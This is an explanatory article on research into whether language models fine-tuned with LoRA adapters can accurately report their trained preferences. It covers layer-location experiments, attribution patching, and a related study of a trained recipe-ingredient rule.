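Atkinson and colleagues trained the preferences into low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method. Its adapters worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning and could reduce the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

A language model consists largely of big matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers, x, into another. An adapter leaves such a matrix, W, as it is and adds the output of two thin matrices, A and B, multiplied by a fixed number s:

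output = Wx + s·BAx

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. In most of this study, A has eight rows and B has eight columns, so the adapter contains 80,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many. Because training changes only A and B, whatever a model learns about its characters is in the adapter. Researchers can remove the adapter from any layer by setting BA to zero there.

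### Good choices without good reports

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on the choices of 100 characters. Choice accuracy, the correlation between learned and target weights, reached about .9 in all five models.

Their reports were much worse. Most of the models started with some faithfulness, probably thanks to common sense, but lost it as they learned the random preferences. Only the 32B model began to recover, and only toward its moderate starting level. The 4B and 8B models ended with negative faithfulness, so they tended to give low numbers to the attributes they favoured.

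The researchers then tried 15 combinations of training settings on the 32B model and kept the best. The table shows two checkpoints, or saved stages, of that run. The middle column is calculated from the number of examples in each training step.

| Checkpoint | Choices seen per character | Choice accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 320 | .82 | about .25 |
| 3000 | 960 | .92 | .83 |

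The model chose well long before it could report how it chose. The faithfulness of its reports then rose steeply, while its choices improved only a little. Examples of reports did not cause this rise.

The researchers selected the settings for this run partly for their faithfulness after 2,000 steps, so the run shows that this result is possible but not that it is typical. The .83 also does not show that Qwen3-32B reports better than GPT-4o, because it is an average over characters while GPT-4o's .54 is a pooled figure, and GPT-4o had seen only 50 different choices per character.

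The researchers saw faithfulness collapse and recover when they trained and tested the model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. When they switched reasoning on for testing, faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training. The model may have been able to work out its preferences in writing before it could state them directly, or common sense may have guided both its reasoned choices and its reasoned reports early in training. The researchers tested only one run with reasoning on.

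The delay also did not appear in Gemma 4, a family of models from Google. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 configurations of a small version and a 31B version. Some of the 31B runs combined choice accuracy of at least .9 with faithfulness of at least .8, and in those runs the two rose together. In every other run with strong choices, faithfulness was .3 or lower. A model can choose very well and still report poorly, so the quality of its choices does not explain the difference in faithfulness.

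### Where the adapter stores the preferences

Qwen3-32B processes text in 64 layers, each of which works on the output of the layers before it. To find which layers held the preferences, the researchers removed the adapter from the first layer, then from the first two, and so on, and measured the model's choices and reports each time. They also did this starting from the last layer. These removals affected the faithful checkpoint five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful one, which suggests that the preferences had moved toward the start of the network. A faithful Gemma 31B adapter also stored its preferences early.

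Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is stored in an early enough layer for the model's existing mechanism for putting tastes into words to use it. Suppose, with made-up layer numbers, that this mechanism is in layer 40 and that Gregor Samsa is choosing between washing machines. If the adapter introduces his dislike of noise in layer 50, it can still tip the answer toward "A", but it comes too late for layer 40 to use in a report. If the adapter introduces it in layer 35, it can affect both the choice and the report. The hypothesis does not explain why training moves the preferences to earlier layers.

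One checkpoint had three times as much training as the other, so the two differ in much besides location. In a second experiment, the researchers controlled the location directly by training adapters in only some of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers. This model had not learned to report accurately when they trained adapters in all 40.

| Layers with a trainable adapter | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| First 10, 15 or 20 | Much higher than with adapters in all layers |
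| All except the first 5, 10 or 15 | Negative |
| Last 20, 15, 10 or 5 | About zero |

The models trained only in their first 10, 15 or 20 layers still chose well, with accuracy of at least .75. Small adapters in the late layers did not improve reports, so adapter size alone does not explain why these models reported better. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the comparison of checkpoints, because the researchers controlled which layers could store the preferences.

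Where models store their preferences may also be relevant to the negative faithfulness of the 4B and 8B models. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that these models store preferences only in the later layers. That would explain uninformative reports, but not reports that are wrong in a consistent direction.

Location also mattered in an earlier study of a different task. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to predict the outputs of a function identified only by a codename, then tested whether the model could describe the function. For the function 3x + 2, adapters in all layers almost never led to correct descriptions, while an adapter in a single early layer often did. The researchers suspect that a single layer works better because it is less prone to overfitting (learning the training examples too narrowly),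 so the adapter's size may have mattered as well as its position. They propose that the original model already represents the relevant concept, that other parts of the network use this representation, and that training makes use of it too.

A small change to a model is enough for it to report its broad tendencies accurately. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched for a single list of numbers that, when added to a model's activations, would make it behave as in the training examples. Those examples contained no self-descriptions, but with the list for risky choices, all of the model's answers about itself correctly described the tendency. With the list for writing insecure code, 87% did.

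A single list of numbers is unlikely to hold both a preference and a separate description of it, so the two probably share a cause. But that cause can be very simple. Wang and colleagues found "cautious" among the top ten words that a similar list for safe choices made more likely. Such a list could push a model toward both cautious options and the word "cautious" without the model detecting anything about itself.

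That explanation is harder to apply to preference weights, because adding the same numbers every time cannot by itself produce 500 weights that differ by character and attribute. Atkinson and colleagues therefore needed a finer way to compare how a model chooses with how it reports.

### Comparing the components behind choices and reports

The researchers first built pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preference weights. They took an early checkpoint of Qwen3-32B, whose reports were unfaithful, and a late one, whose reports were faithful. They froze both and trained a second, very small adapter on top of each. Within each pair, both new adapters learned the same new character's choices from the same data. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both models had choice accuracy of at least .9. Faithfulness was below .3 in every model built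 on the early checkpoint and above .9 in every model built on the late one.

They then estimated how much each component of a small adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. Switching off the components one at a time would take too long, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in one part of a network would change its output. The procedure has four steps:

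1. Give the model a choice prompt and turn the whole small adapter up from off to on in seven steps.
2. At each step, compare the model's predictions with those it makes when the adapter is fully on. For choices, the comparison covers the answer "A" or "B", and for reports, the digits and minus signs of the five numbers.
3. Multiply each component's output by the gradient of this gap with respect to that output. Average the products over the seven steps and 50 prompts to get the component's score for choosing.
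4. Repeat the process with report prompts to get its score for reporting.

This gives two long lists of scores for each model, c for choosing and r for reporting. The researchers compared them by cosine similarity:

similarity = (c · r) / (|c| × |r|)

The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Here is a made-up example with four components, in which two models report in the same way but choose differently:

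| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 | Similarity to reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting, both models | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | |
| Choosing, first model | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | .96 |
| Choosing, second model | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | .16 |

The real similarities averaged .34 for the faithful models and .08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of .26 with a 95% interval of .16 to .36. In the faithful models, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful models, the contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but those to choosing peaked at layer 49, which fits the idea that their preferences came in too late to inform the reports.

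The result does not depend on how the researchers selected the pairs, since the difference was .21 with ten pairs chosen at random. However, the adapter must be turned up gradually enough. The difference was at most .10 with three or fewer steps and between .26 and .31 with four or more.

Similar scores do not prove that the components do the same job. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) developed a version of attribution patching with this gradual scaling, and they warn that overlap between two sets of components cannot replace a test of what the components do. To run such a test, Atkinson and colleagues ranked an adapter's matrices by their importance for choosing, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the full adapter's effect on reports came back. They also ranked the matrices by their importance for reporting and measured how much of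 the effect on choices came back. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect.

Some of that advantage may be unrelated to sharing. Faithful adapters also recovered more of the effect when the researchers switched on matrices at random. Atkinson and colleagues consider this consistent with greater sharing, but a random selection doesn't depend on which matrices matter for the other task. The result could equally mean that the effects of faithful adapters are spread more evenly, so that any handful of matrices restores a good part of them. A cleaner measure of sharing would be how much more of the effect the ranked selection recovers than the random one in each group.

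### Does this show that the reports are grounded?

In faithful adapters, switching on the components behind Gregor Samsa's choices had a considerable effect on the reports. It would be expected to have little effect if the model stored his dislike of noise in one place and a description of it in another, so the result counts against the reports coming from a wholly separate cached fact.

The result fits an intermediate reading, in which training stores the preference once and the model uses it both to choose and to report. Causal bypassing would then be less of a worry, because the report would depend on the same stored preference that drives the choice.

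The evidence is still coarse, because even a small matrix could contain both a preference and a separate description of that preference, in which case switching the matrix on would restore both.

A more serious problem is that every faithful model starts from the late checkpoint and every unfaithful model from the early one, so the 32 pairs cover many characters but only two starting points. The late checkpoint might raise the similarity for a reason unrelated to grounding, such as longer training. Repeating the comparison on several faithful and unfaithful checkpoints with equal amounts of training would help. The Gemma runs might provide such checkpoints, but the researchers used those runs only for the layer experiments.

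Atkinson and colleagues also looked for the same relationship within a single checkpoint. At checkpoint 1000, the model reported the weights of some of its 100 characters much more accurately than those of others, and similarity correlated with faithfulness at .197, with a 95% interval of .006 to .375. Similarity therefore accounts for about 4% of the variance in faithfulness, and they call the correlation "a sign of life rather than a standalone finding". A weak correlation is not surprising, because they estimated each character's weights from only 16 choices, and some reports may have been accurate merely because the random weights happened to agree with common sense. Still, the clear result comes entirely from comparing two checkpoints.

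The method also cannot reliably classify a single model as faithful or unfaithful. The similarities vary more among faithful models (standard deviation .26) than among unfaithful ones (.10). If both groups were normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between their averages would misclassify about three in ten faithful models and one in ten unfaithful ones.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that accurate models with low similarity may be "correct confabulators", which give the right numbers through an ungrounded mechanism. If so, the similarity measure detects grounding and not just accuracy. But the low scores could also be measurement errors, and the study has no independent test of grounding to distinguish between these explanations.

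A model could look up Gregor Samsa's dislike of noise without comparing the two washing machines, so even a perfect similarity would not show that it monitors its decisions as it makes them. Atkinson and colleagues use "introspection" for any report that is accurate and grounded, so a report based on a shared stored preference could qualify, but the shared preference alone would not meet the second-order standard of Singh and colleagues.

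### A trained rule that models could not list

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, September 2026) gives another example of models whose reports don't match their behaviour. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version learned to imitate recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, and another was rewarded for leaving them out. Neither version was given the rule in words.

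| | Before training | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked what it would use, leaves out all five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Asked what it would avoid, number of the five it names | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Asked what a chef would use, includes at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The third row suggests that training suppressed the names of the banned ingredients in general, even in answers about other people's cooking. A model cannot report that it avoids butter without writing "butter", so this suppression would explain the fall in the second row. The fall does not mean that the model lost knowledge of itself, because before training it had no rule to report and any banned ingredient it named was a coincidence.

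Agarwal concludes that the model fails only when asked to list the rule, because it could still say what it would use. It was 87.8% accurate at predicting which of the five ingredients its recipes would leave out, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. But only 19% of the recipes in that test left out garlic, which is puzzling because the trained models otherwise produced recipes free of all five ingredients at least 94% of the time. Saying what one would put in a dish is also very close to the task the model was trained on, so it could answer correctly without using any knowledge of the rule.

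Agarwal added 20 examples that named all five ingredients to the imitation training, but the lists did not improve. Plunkett and colleagues found that 50 examples of correct reports were enough to improve GPT-4o's reports, but those examples were all of the data in its second round of training, while Agarwal's 20 were about 2% of the data.

Agarwal did not compare the components behind the recipes and the lists, but if the same suppression affects both, they share a cause that makes the lists worse. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity between choosing and reporting as sufficient evidence that a model's reports are accurate. That may hold for preference weights, where a model can write any number, but a model trained to avoid certain words could show high similarity and still describe its behavior falsely.
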